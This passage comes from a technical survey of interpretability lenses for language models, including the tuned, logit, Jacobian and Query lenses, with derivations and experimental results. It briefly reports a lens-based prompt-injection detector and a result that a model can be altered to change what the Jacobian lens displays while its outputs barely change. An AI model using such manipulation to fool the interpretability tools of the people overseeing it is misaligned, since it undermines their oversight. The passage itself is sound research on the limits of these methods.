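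In another experiment, they replaced the attention step in every block after a given layer with a linear function of the state at the same position, so no information could then move between positions. From about layer 7, this predicted the output better than a single matrix did, and did less damage than replacing the MLPs or the normalisation. Much of what later layers add at a position is therefore predictable from the state already there, which agrees with Yoo's local maps.

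### Accuracy and transfer

Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain predictions are. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens on every Pythia model and on GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between models. For the GPT-Neo models, they included the last layer in both lenses, as nostalgebraist had done to improve the logit lens.

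A translator trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest increase in loss. In Pythia 12B, this penalty was larger when the two layers' covariances were less similar (the correlation between penalty and similarity was −0.78). It was also larger when translators trained on layers with the two outlier dimensions were used on layers without them than in the reverse case, probably because those translators depended on the outlier dimensions. Low penalties are consistent with slow drift, but they would also occur if the translators did little except add similar constants.

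Translators also transfer to fine-tuned models. Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA 13B and used them on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, keeping Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On conversations, they did about as well as translators trained on Vicuna. On general text, the divergence from the model's output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte. Yom Din and colleagues tested transfer between kinds of text by swapping maps trained on Wikipedia with maps trained on news articles. The swap lowered GPT-2's precision by 5.5% to 8% and made almost no difference for BERT.

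Linear readouts don't always transfer well. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a linear probe (a classifier trained on a layer's states) scored 0.77 to 0.83 on states produced with the original prompt, but only 0.16 to 0.73 after researchers optimised the prompt for the task. Padding the prompt to the same length caused a similar drop, so the change in states doesn't necessarily mean that the model solves the task in a new way.

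The choice of lens doesn't always affect a study's conclusions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can be used to explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses and found no sign that this changed the results, but the check used only 100 prompts and one random seed.

### Directions that matter to the lens and to the model

Accurate predictions don't show that the lens uses the same information as the model. Belrose and colleagues tested this with causal basis extraction, which first finds the directions that matter most to the lens. Let $f(x)$ be the lens's output distribution, and let $r(x, v)$ be the state with its component along $v$ replaced by the average over many texts. The influence of $v$ is

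$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(r(x, v))\big)\right]$$

The procedure searches for the unit vector with the greatest influence, then for the most influential vector perpendicular to it, and so on. It replaces the component along each vector with its average instead of zero because zero could be an abnormal value for the model.

They then erased each direction from the model's own states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but almost none on the model.

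This is good evidence that the lens doesn't depend on information the model ignores. It's weaker evidence that the lens captures everything the model uses, because the model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens and responded even to the least influential directions. Differences in variance between directions could also explain part of the correlation. Erasing a direction along which states vary widely changes the state more, so it would tend to affect both outputs even if the lens and the model used the direction differently.

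The second test, stimulus-response alignment, checks whether the two outputs change in the same way. At one position, Belrose and colleagues replaced the state's component in the space of the ten most influential directions with the component from a different text. Let $s_w$ be the resulting change in the lens's log-probability for token $w$, and $r_w$ the change in the model's. After subtracting the average of each, weighted by the model's original probabilities $p(w)$, they computed

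$$\frac{\sum_w p(w)\, s_w\, r_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w p(w)\, s_w^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_w p(w)\, r_w^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the two sets of changes are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. In Pythia 160M, alignment increased with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Each lens was tested on its own ten directions, so the difference reflects both the choice of directions and the quality of the readout.

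### Predicting what the model has not yet computed

A lens could pass both tests and still misrepresent the layer it is applied to. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" by representing France in its middle layers and working out Paris in later ones. An accurate description of a middle layer would include "France". But the tuned lens is trained to predict "Paris", and its matrix can do this by mapping the direction for France to one that the unembedding matrix decodes as "Paris". The lens would then be performing a step that the model performs only in later layers.

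Replacing France with Germany in the middle layers would change both the lens's prediction and the model's from Paris to Berlin. Causal basis extraction would show that both predictions depend on the country, and stimulus-response alignment would be high. These tests compare the lens with the model's final output, so they don't show whether the answer already existed at a given layer.

A lens can only reproduce steps that later layers carry out in much the same way across many texts, because it applies the same matrix to every text. The model may use its representation of France to predict "French" in one text and "euro" in another, and the lens can't produce the right one unless the state also encodes which is needed.

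Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether lenses reveal intermediate concepts in Anthropic's Claude models. On six kinds of prompt in which the model needs a concept that isn't its next token, they measured how highly each lens ranked that concept. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens, and both did worse than the researchers' own Jacobian lens. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two kinds of prompt where the next token was a full stop or a line break. Yet at every depth, it was the best of the three at predicting the model's output.

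They also removed the direction that each lens assigned to the intermediate concept in multi-step questions. Removing the tuned lens's direction changed the model's output only about half as much as removing the Jacobian lens's. So the tuned lens's directions for particular words can be poor guides to the model's reasoning, even though the directions that the lens as a whole depends on matter to the model.

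Image inputs cause a similar problem, since predicting the next token may have little to do with what a patch of an image shows. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to visual tokens, the vectors through which an image encoder passes an image to a language model. The tuned lens produced a higher share of interpretable words than the logit lens in one combination of encoder and language model, by 1.8 percentage points, and a lower share in the other three. In one of those three, it helped in early layers but fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31.

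A lens can still be useful even if it doesn't describe the model's computation. In the tuned lens paper, a detector that flagged unusual sequences of predictions across layers recognised prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input) almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a baseline that measured only how unusual the middle layer's state was, without translating that state into words, did at least as well on eight of the nine.

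Pettyjohn and colleagues used lenses to choose where to intervene, with mixed results. When they added missing facts to help a model answer two-step questions, intervening at the layer they chose with their lens achieved 61% of the maximum possible gain in an 8-billion-parameter model and 82% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Intervening at the final layer achieved 34% and 66%. For toxic language, the lens was a poor guide in the 8-billion-parameter model. MLP outputs showed the least toxicity through the lens, but changing them reduced toxicity the most. Changing MLP inputs, which showed a lot of toxicity through the lens, made the model more toxic.

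### Frequent tokens in early layers

If an early state says little about the next token, the lens can lower its loss by predicting tokens that are common everywhere. This follows from the loss. Suppose the lens ignores the state and always gives the same distribution $q$. With $\bar p$ as the model's average output distribution, the loss is

$$-\sum_w \bar p(w) \log q(w) + \text{constant}$$

The minimum is at $q = \bar p$, so the best such lens always gives each token its average probability. This lens is useless, but it would have zero bias because bias compares only averages. More generally, if a lens could learn a separate constant for each token's score, training it to the optimum would make its average probabilities match the model's. The tuned lens has only $d$ constants, so its match is approximate, but its low bias still results largely from how it is trained and is not evidence that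 it decodes the state correctly.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* because their main finding depends on it. They applied the tuned lens to four models and found that its top predictions in early layers were mostly common tokens. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third at the end. About 80% of those early predictions changed by the final layer. They conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as they gather context.

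To check whether the lens favoured common tokens, they compared its average token probabilities at early layers with the final layer's and found that the two matched. As the derivation shows, a lens that ignored the state would also pass this check. But the comparison helps explain the high share of common tokens. If "the" has a probability of 5% in every context and no other token has more, it is always the top prediction, even though its average probability matches the final layer's.

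They also retrained the lens with the updates for "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. The word was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, so they attribute these predictions to the states. This evidence is weaker if the reduction mainly removed positions where "the" was the model's own prediction. The lens could then still learn how common the word is from other positions, because the target is a full distribution that gives "the" some probability almost everywhere.

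Gupta and colleagues' best evidence is an intervention that doesn't depend on the lens. When models answered multiple-choice questions, the lens showed that the valid answers ranked highest by the middle layers and that the model chose among them later. To test this, they took states from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted them into runs on questions with the answers A to D. The models still answered with a letter when the states were inserted in early layers, but switched to "positive" or "negative" when they were inserted in late layers. The switch happened where the lens predicted in three models but not in Llama 3 8B, where the lens ranked "neutral" highly although it wasn't an option. The experiment supports what the lens showed in the middle layers, but it doesn't show where the common tokens in the first layers come from.

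Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that the top tokens can come from the lens. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. Without its learned constant, the lens gave almost the same output as the logit lens, so its advantage at those depths came from the constant, which is the same for every input. Gupta and colleagues studied different models, so their lenses may behave differently. One could test this by replacing each state with the average state and checking whether the same tokens still rank highest.

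Even when a lens does use an early state, its output may partly reflect what the lens learned in training rather than what the state contains. A standard check for this in probing research is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Random labels carry no linguistic information, so success shows only that the probe can memorise. The probe's accuracy on a real task is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds its accuracy on the control.

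Belrose and colleagues cite this work and argue that training the lens on the model's own output removes the incentive to learn more than the model has learned. That is true of knowledge the model lacks, but the lens could still learn what the model computes only in later layers, because those layers produce the output it is trained to match.

According to Gupta and colleagues, the 1,000 most frequent tokens make up about 60% of English Wikipedia text. The largest GPT-2's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, so if the embeddings of those tokens are linearly independent, an affine map can send each one to any chosen state. A translator for the first layers could therefore memorise a separate prediction for each common token. A control task for the tuned lens could test this by pairing each token with a random next token and measuring how well a translator learns the pairs at each layer.

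### Representation lenses and the choice of map

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni trained tuned lenses, which they call representation lenses, to study the geometry of the layers in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Training took between a few hours and four days on two GPUs. At the first layer, the tuned lens's top token matched the model's final prediction at about 20–33% of positions. The logit lens's top token matched it at about 1% of positions in the early layers, and at less than about 10% until the last part of the network.

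They conclude that information about the prediction is present from the start but not in the directions that the unembedding matrix uses. A first-layer match rate of 20% or more is too high for a lens that always gives the same token, but that rate could still come from the current token alone, as when "of" makes "the" likely. Training a translator on the token embeddings would show how much of the match rate the current token explains.

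To locate the information, Lombardo and colleagues took the part of each translator's matrix that differs from the identity, found the directions of the state that it changes most, and compared these directions between neighbouring layers. In all eight models, the similarity rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers, stayed fairly level for about three fifths, and fell over the rest. Deeper models had a longer middle phase, but their first and last phases were hardly longer. The researchers interpret the phases as proposing candidates for the next token, choosing among them, and rewriting the chosen one in the directions of the unembedding matrix.

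This reading requires the translator's matrix to reflect the model's geometry, but many matrices can give the same predictions. For example, multiplying both $A_l$ and $b_l$ by 2 doesn't change the predictions, because the final normalisation removes the factor of 2. The predictions also don't constrain how the matrix acts on directions in which the states don't vary.

Pettyjohn and colleagues found that such differences are large in practice. In the smallest GPT-2, they compared an unrestricted translator with one restricted to a rank-64 correction. The two predicted the output at the last layer almost equally well, with KL divergences within 7% of each other. But the 64 strongest directions of the unrestricted translator's correction contained only 59% of its squared size, and keeping only those directions raised the divergence by 54%. The restricted translator had therefore learned a different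 correction, not a compressed version of the unrestricted one.

The GPT-2 results weaken one step in the argument for the three phases. Lombardo and colleagues found that low-rank lenses predict as well as full ones and inferred that a few directions dominate a translator, but this doesn't follow. The phases could still be real, since the pattern appears in two model families and when several different numbers of directions are compared. But all the translators started from the identity and had the same training settings, so they may share features that come from training. Lombardo and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest testing the phases by intervening on the models. Comparing the phases found with low-rank and unrestricted translators of the same model would also show whether the phases depend on the choice of map.

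## Can the model's own derivatives supply the translation?

A trained translator can perform steps that the model performs only in later layers, because it is trained only to match the final prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. This lens has no such training. Its map is the derivative of the final state with respect to an earlier one, averaged over many texts.

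### How the lens works

A small change to the state at layer $l$ and position $t$ travels through the remaining layers. It alters the final state at the same position and, through attention, at later positions too. The derivative of each of these effects is a $d \times d$ matrix, and the lens averages them over prompts, source positions $t$ and target positions $t'$:

$$\bar J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\ t,\ t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial x^L_{t'}}{\partial x^l_t}\right]$$

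To read a state, one multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's own final steps:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(\bar J_l\, x^l_t)\big)$$

Setting $\bar J_l = I$ gives the logit lens. Each row of $W_U \bar J_l$ is a direction for one token, called its lens vector. Moving a state along a token's lens vector makes the model, on average, more likely to produce that token now or later.

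Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. For each sequence, they ran the model forwards once and then propagated derivatives backwards once for each of the $d$ coordinates of the target state. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model, the target was the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. With ten sequences, the lens already found intermediate concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did.

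This procedure does not fit the map to a decoding target, so no training objective pushes the map toward predicting the output or encoding which tokens are common. However, it replaces a nonlinear computation with an average of linear approximations. A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole state. Suppose a later neuron outputs $\max(0, a - 2)$ for a feature with value $a$. At $a = 3$ the derivative is 1, so the lens gives 3, whereas the neuron outputs 1.

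Unlike regression, derivatives can distinguish a copy made by an MLP from the same information brought in from other positions by an attention head. The derivative holds the other positions' states at layer $l$ fixed, so it includes the MLP's copy and leaves out what the head brings in.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that $e_1$ records whether a statement is true. When the prompt asks for an honest answer, one more unit along $e_1$ raises the score of the token "True" by 1. When the prompt asks for a lie, it lowers the score by 1. If half the prompts are of each kind, the average effect is

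$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$$

The lens would show no connection between $e_1$ and "True", although the model uses $e_1$ on every prompt. If three quarters of the prompts asked for honesty, the average effect would be 0.5, which doesn't match the effect on any single prompt.

The direct path doesn't cancel in this way. In Query Lens, Lee and colleagues multiply out the layers' Jacobians. For the effect at the same position, this gives $I + M_c$, where $I$ is the direct path and $M_c$ is the sum of all mediated paths in context $c$. The average over contexts is $I + \mathbb{E}[M_c]$, so it keeps a mediated path only to the extent that the path's effect is consistent across contexts.

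This helps explain why the lens can find intermediate concepts. Suppose later layers turn the direction for France into the direction for "Paris" with a strength of 2, but only in the 5% of contexts where a capital is needed. The average strength is then 0.1, while the direct path to "France" has a strength of 1, so the readout still ranks "France" higher. But averaging also limits the lens as a correction for basis drift, because the lens can follow a feature to a new direction only if the layers move that feature in much the same way in most contexts.

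In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) measured the cancellation by expressing each Jacobian's size on a scale where the identity matrix scores 1. In Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times, Jacobians for single prompts score 1.3 to 1.5 near the target. Over distances of more than one pass through the 48 layers, the average across prompts scores only 0.13 to 0.3, because the direction of the response depends on the prompt. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers, the averaged Jacobian spanning 39 layers scores 0.46, and its top token matches the model's final output only 2% of the time. Yet on a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the same averaged Jacobian recovers "Italy", which the prompt never mentions. Wang and Reid conclude that a few directions on which prompts agree survive the averaging.

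Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, describe which directions these are. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they write the strength of the lens's response as a product:

$$\lVert \bar J_l\, v \rVert = a(v)\ \rho_\tau(v)\ \rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect on later states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1, and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). In the example with honest and lying prompts, $\rho_c$ is 0, so the product is 0 however large the effect is. The lens gives more weight to directions whose effects are large and stay the same across tokens and texts. A document's topic could have such a direction, but the type of the current word changes too quickly to have one.

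They tested this on held-out text in four open models. The directions the lens responds to most scored higher on all three factors than lower-ranked ones, and lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones. Part of this result follows from the definition, because the lens's leading directions maximise the product. Beyond that, the experiment showed that each factor separately falls with rank and that the pattern holds on new text.

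Ostrow and colleagues also warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians being averaged. For instance, if the Jacobian rotates the state by 90 degrees in half the contexts and by −90 degrees in the other half, the average is the zero matrix, even though each rotation preserves all the information. Their formula starts at the position after the source, so it omits the direct path, the part that can't cancel in the average.

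### Is the average a regression in disguise?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, connect the lens to least squares. Suppose that the earlier state $x$ follows a normal distribution and determines the later state $f(x)$. A result known as Stein's lemma then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(x), x)\ \mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}$$

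The right-hand side is the matrix of the best affine map from $x$ to $f(x)$, so under these assumptions averaging the derivatives would give the same matrix as fitting a regression.

Neither assumption holds in a transformer. The final state also depends on other positions, so information that a head brings in from them can show up in the regression as a copy. The distribution of states matters too. For example, $f(x) = \tanh(3x)$ is a smooth step from −1 to 1. If $x$ is always either −1 or 1, the output is ±0.995 and the regression slope is 0.995, but the average derivative is only 0.03 because the function is nearly flat at both points. If $x$ followed a normal distribution, many of its values would fall on the steep part in the middle, and the regression slope would equal the average derivative.

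Yan and colleagues derive a correction for distributions that aren't normal, and add a term for the error that remains because no linear map can reproduce a curved function. In Qwen3-8B, both the correction and the remaining error shrink as the source layer gets closer to the target. Yan and colleagues suggest this explains why the lens fails in early layers. Ostrow and colleagues object to starting from the normal case because transformers have outlier dimensions and massive activations. The correction covers such states in principle, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the comparison with regression is still useful when the correction is large.

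Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total squared size. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or to a nearby one. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or respond to many earlier ones. This concentration helps the direct path matter even though only 128 of the 8,256 pairs in a 128-token sequence link a position to itself. Averaging over only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made the lens better at finding intermediate concepts, which suggests that the rest mostly add noise.

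### Responses to states that never occur

A derivative covers every possible small change to a state, including changes that lead to states no text produces. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model's behaviour on real text doesn't determine how it responds to such changes.

A small example shows why. Suppose a state has two coordinates and always lies on the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. Add this term to one of the model's outputs:

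$$b\, x_1 (x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1)$$

The bracket is zero everywhere on the circle, so the output never changes. But if the states are spread evenly around the circle, the average derivative with respect to $x_1$ rises by $b$, which can be any number. Mackey and colleagues prove more generally that two smooth functions can agree on every state that occurs and still have average Jacobians that differ by any chosen matrix, as long as that matrix maps to zero every direction that runs along the set of those states at every point. They also show in practice that someone can alter what the lens displays while barely changing a model's outputs.

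One possible fix is to keep only the derivatives along the set of real states, which Mackey and colleagues tested in three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They estimated the relevant directions from the embeddings and the layers' own derivatives. The restricted lens was much worse than the full lens at finding intermediate concepts, because its derivatives increasingly cancelled out in middle and late layers. Most of the full lens's success came from responses to changes that lead away from real states.

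They think training makes those responses informative in practice, but nothing guarantees which information the responses preserve. A readout from the lens therefore needs an intervention to confirm that the model uses the concept on that input.

### Changing coordinates or looking further ahead?

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens "corrects for representational changes" between layers, which the logit lens ignores. They compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt, and the Jacobian lens had a modest advantage over the logit lens on two and a substantial one on four. One prompt requires the model to think of Mars and then its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments in the lower ones.

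Interventions support the readouts. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues measured a state's coordinates along the two lens vectors, exchanged them and left the rest of the state unchanged. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5, more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions. Swaps were less reliable in a second test, where several different questions relied on the same concept. Only 76 of 192 worked, including 42 of 48 for countries but none of the 48 for numbers.

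It is less certain that a change of coordinates explains the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens. The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later positions, so a concept that the model will mention ten words later can rank highly even if every layer uses the same coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues tried a version restricted to the source position and report that their qualitative results don't depend on such choices. But an outside reviewer invited by Anthropic concluded from their comparison that this version beats the logit lens only slightly. If the reviewer is right, most of the measured advantage comes from counting effects on later positions.

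The angle between the two lenses' vectors for the same token roughly measures how far directions move. The average cosine is near zero in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, then climbs to about 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees), and approaches 1 in the last few layers. The measure is rough because $\bar J_l$ also includes effects on other positions and new content that later layers compute.

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 in every model, regardless of depth. Lens readouts were coherent from about layer 38 to layer 92, then mostly showed the next token. In the first third of the layers, the token scores looked almost random and the lens vectors collapsed into a small subspace. The researchers don't know whether early layers lack content that the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it, though the states in those layers contain at least the identity of the current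 token.

One experiment suggests that something in the model changes near layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually varied the proportions. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about layer 38 it jumped from one country to the other at a threshold. They measured this without the lens, so the jump isn't an artefact of it.

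The jump may also explain why the lens fails before that point. Ordinary text always contains one country or the other, which puts the state on a flat part of the step. As with $\tanh(3x)$, the derivative there is close to zero even though the output depends completely on the input.

### Lens vectors and the model's weights

If lens vectors describe concepts in a layer's own coordinates, the weights of neighbouring layers should read and write along them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by feeding single directions into the next layer's MLP and dividing the length of its output by the length for random directions. For lens vectors, this ratio was about 1 in early layers and rose to roughly 10 in the middle range. For the output vectors of the preceding layer's neurons, it was about 1 throughout.

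They also compared each neuron's weight vector with a pool containing equal numbers of lens vectors and weight vectors from neurons in adjacent layers. The closest match was a lens vector for about 15% of neurons before the middle range, and for 60–65% within it. In a similar test, they sorted sparse autoencoder features into six equal groups by how strongly each aligned with a few lens vectors. In early parts of the middle range, the input weights of up to 42% of neurons best matched the most aligned group, compared with 6% for the least aligned. Matches with output weights peaked in later layers, which may mean that layers mostly read these directions first and write to them afterwards.

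In attention layers, the matrices that move information responded strongly to lens vectors, while those that determine where to attend responded less. Gurnee and colleagues then switched off the 1% of heads in the middle range of layers that best preserved lens vectors when copying them. At the layers most affected, 67% of the 25 highest-ranked tokens in the readout stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads in the same layers. The model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

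Some of these results follow from how the lens works. The average derivative is largest for directions that later layers amplify, and the next MLP is one of those layers. Using autoencoder features only partly avoids the problem, because the researchers sorted them by their alignment with the lens.

The tests also compare only neighbouring layers. They support the claim that a lens vector suits its own layer's coordinates, but they don't show that two distant layers are connected. Lens vectors also don't capture most of what layers exchange, since sparse combinations of them never explained more than 10% of the variation in states beyond what random directions explained.

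### Results on other models

Other researchers have applied the lens to open models. *J-Space*, a community article from July 2026, gives one example from the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. On a prompt about an animal that spins webs, "spiders" appears in the lens at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

An independent test on GPT-2 small and medium had the opposite result. The logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting each of the five tokens after that. Leaving the first positions of each text out of the average made the Jacobian lens's early-layer ranks up to 20 times better, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

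The same test showed that rank scores can be misleading. Like the tuned lens's loss, they reward a lens for predicting common tokens, whatever the state contains. When the experimenter set all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries to zero, the Jacobian lens seemed to perform best at seven of the 11 layers in the small model. But its top-ranked token across 60 prompts was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces, and the entries left nonzero belonged to two outlier dimensions.

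The lens's failure on the next token doesn't contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who found that their lens did worst of the three at that task in most layers of Sonnet 4.5 and consider this a strength. The GPT-2 test also didn't look for intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The failure on later tokens is harder to explain, because averaging over later positions should help their lens on those tokens.

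Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, show re-encoding more clearly. In Ouro, a lens aimed at the final state showed only punctuation during the first three passes. Wang and Reid then fitted a separate lens for the end of each pass, and these showed meaningful concepts from the second pass on. On the prompt about the boot-shaped country, "Italy" was present in both the second and third passes. But the average map from the second pass to the third reduced the "Italy" component to about a tenth of its normal value, while the state as a whole kept 27–46% of its size.

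Ouro is trained to produce a readable prediction at the end of every pass. Wang and Reid conclude that each pass converts its results into the vocabulary's directions, and that the next pass re-encodes them nonlinearly. The information is preserved, but no single average matrix can capture this re-encoding.

Huginn repeats a block of four layers and has no such requirement. A lens could follow content for only about two of the 16 repetitions, but the model kept that content available through all 16, apparently by recomputing it from the input each time.

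## Can translation repair the reading of weights, and what does it cost in faithfulness?

Affine translators and averaged Jacobians can make the states of some earlier layers more readable. Weight vectors need separate treatment because a neuron's output vector is a change to a state and never occurs as a state by itself.

### The repaired formulas

Write a translator from layer $l$ to a later layer $m$ as $x \mapsto Tx + b$, where $T$ is a matrix and $b$ a constant. Suppose a neuron in layer $l$ has output vector $v$ and activation $g$. It changes the state from $x$ to $x + gv$, so the translated state changes by

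$$\big(T(x + gv) + b\big) - \big(Tx + b\big) = g\,Tv$$

The constant cancels, so only the matrix applies to a weight vector. The repaired vocabulary reading and the repaired virtual weight are therefore

$$W_U\,T\,v \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_{in}^m\,T\,W_{out}^l$$

For the vocabulary reading, $T$ has to run to the last layer. Setting $T = I$ gives the original readings.

Input vectors are translated with the transpose of $T$. If a neuron in layer $m$ has input vector $w$, its dot product with the translated state is $w \cdot Tx = (T^T w) \cdot x$, so in layer $l$'s coordinates its input vector is $T^T w$. To interpret the neuron in terms of tokens, the analyst uses a translator that starts at the embeddings and computes $W_E^T\, T^T w$. This works even if $T$ has no inverse.

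### Total effects instead of connections

If $T$ correctly describes how the layers in between respond, $Tv$ is the original vector plus everything those layers write because of it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, layer 2 moves nine tenths of the plural feature from $e_1$ to $e_2$. The correct $T$ is $I + J$, which turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.1, 0.9)$. The repair changes the virtual weights of the two neurons in layer 3 from 1 and 0 to 0.1 and 0.9, which match the total effects.

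The repaired weights better predict what happens when layer 1 writes a plural value, but they no longer describe a connection between two components. A repaired weight of 0.1 could come from a weak direct connection or, as here, from a strong one that layer 2 nearly cancels. The difference matters when editing the model, because deleting layer 2's neuron would raise the first layer-3 neuron's input from 0.1 to 1, which can't be inferred from the repaired weight alone.

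Repaired weights also can't be summed with the other paths in a circuit diagram. The path from layer 1 through layer 2 to the second layer-3 neuron has strength $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$. An analyst who draws this path and also a repaired edge of 0.9 from layer 1 to layer 3 counts the same effect twice and gets 1.8. For the first layer-3 neuron, the sum is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, which has the wrong sign.

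### A connection that regression invents

So far $T$ has described what the layers do, but a translator fitted to states describes which states occur together. Suppose the earlier state holds two features, $a$ and $b$, along separate directions, and one coordinate of the later state equals $a + c$, where an attention head brings in $c$ from other tokens. For instance, $b$ might record that the current word is French and $c$ that the surrounding words are French, so $b$ and $c$ are correlated. Let their correlation be 0.8, let $a$ be uncorrelated with both, and let all three have mean 0 and variance 1.

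The regression coefficient for $b$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a + c,\ b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)} = 0.8$$

The regression therefore predicts the later coordinate as $a + 0.8b$. This explains 82% of its variance, compared with 50% for $a$ alone, and would do as well on new text in which the correlation holds. But changing $b$ while the model runs does not change the later coordinate, $a + c$. A neuron that writes along $b$'s direction correctly has an original virtual weight of 0 with a later neuron that reads this coordinate, but the repair changes that weight to 0.8.

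Regression can also hide a real connection. If an intermediate layer subtracts $0.8b$ from the coordinate, the coordinate becomes $a - 0.8b + c$. The regression coefficient for $b$ is now 0, even though increasing $b$ by 1 lowers the coordinate by 0.8.

The tuned lens can make the same errors because it also learns from states that occur together in text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the lens's training objective "correlational rather than causal". A derivative holds the other tokens' states fixed, so it gives the correct answers, 0 and −0.8. The problem extends beyond translators. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network.

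### Translating features with derivatives

Query Lens, which Lee and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, uses derivatives to interpret the features of sparse autoencoders. Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector $w$, which they call the key feature, determines which states activate it. Its decoder vector $v$, the value feature, is what it adds to the reconstructed state. The same formulas would work for a neuron's input and output vectors.

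Query Lens carries the value feature forward to the logits and the key feature back to the input. With the blocks numbered in order, the two lists of token scores are

$$s_{value} = W_U\,(I + J^L)\cdots(I + J^{l+1})\,v$$

$$s_{key} = \hat{E}^T\,\big[(I + J^l)\cdots(I + J^1)\big]^T w$$

Each column of $\hat{E}$ is the difference between one token's embedding and the current token's, scaled to length 1. The second list therefore shows which tokens would activate the feature most if they replaced the current one. Automatic differentiation carries a single vector through the layers, so including all the paths takes only one forward or backward pass.

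The Jacobians depend on the text, so Lee and colleagues computed them on a sample of about 33,000 tokens. The choice of sample made little difference. In the smallest GPT-2, they repeated the procedure on three samples and compared the top 25 tokens. Of the tokens that appeared in any of the three lists, 83% to 89% appeared in all three.

They tested the top 25 tokens in two ways. For the input score, they collected at least 20 sentences in which a feature was active and took the token that activated it most in each. For the output score, they fixed the feature at a raised activation while the model continued neutral openings such as "Findings show that", and took the 25 tokens whose rank rose most. Each score is the share of the tokens taken that also appear in the feature's top 25. They sampled 100 features from every layer of GPT-2 and from four layers of each other model.

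| Model | Input score: logit lens | Input score: Query Lens | Output score: logit lens | Output score: tuned lens | Output score: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

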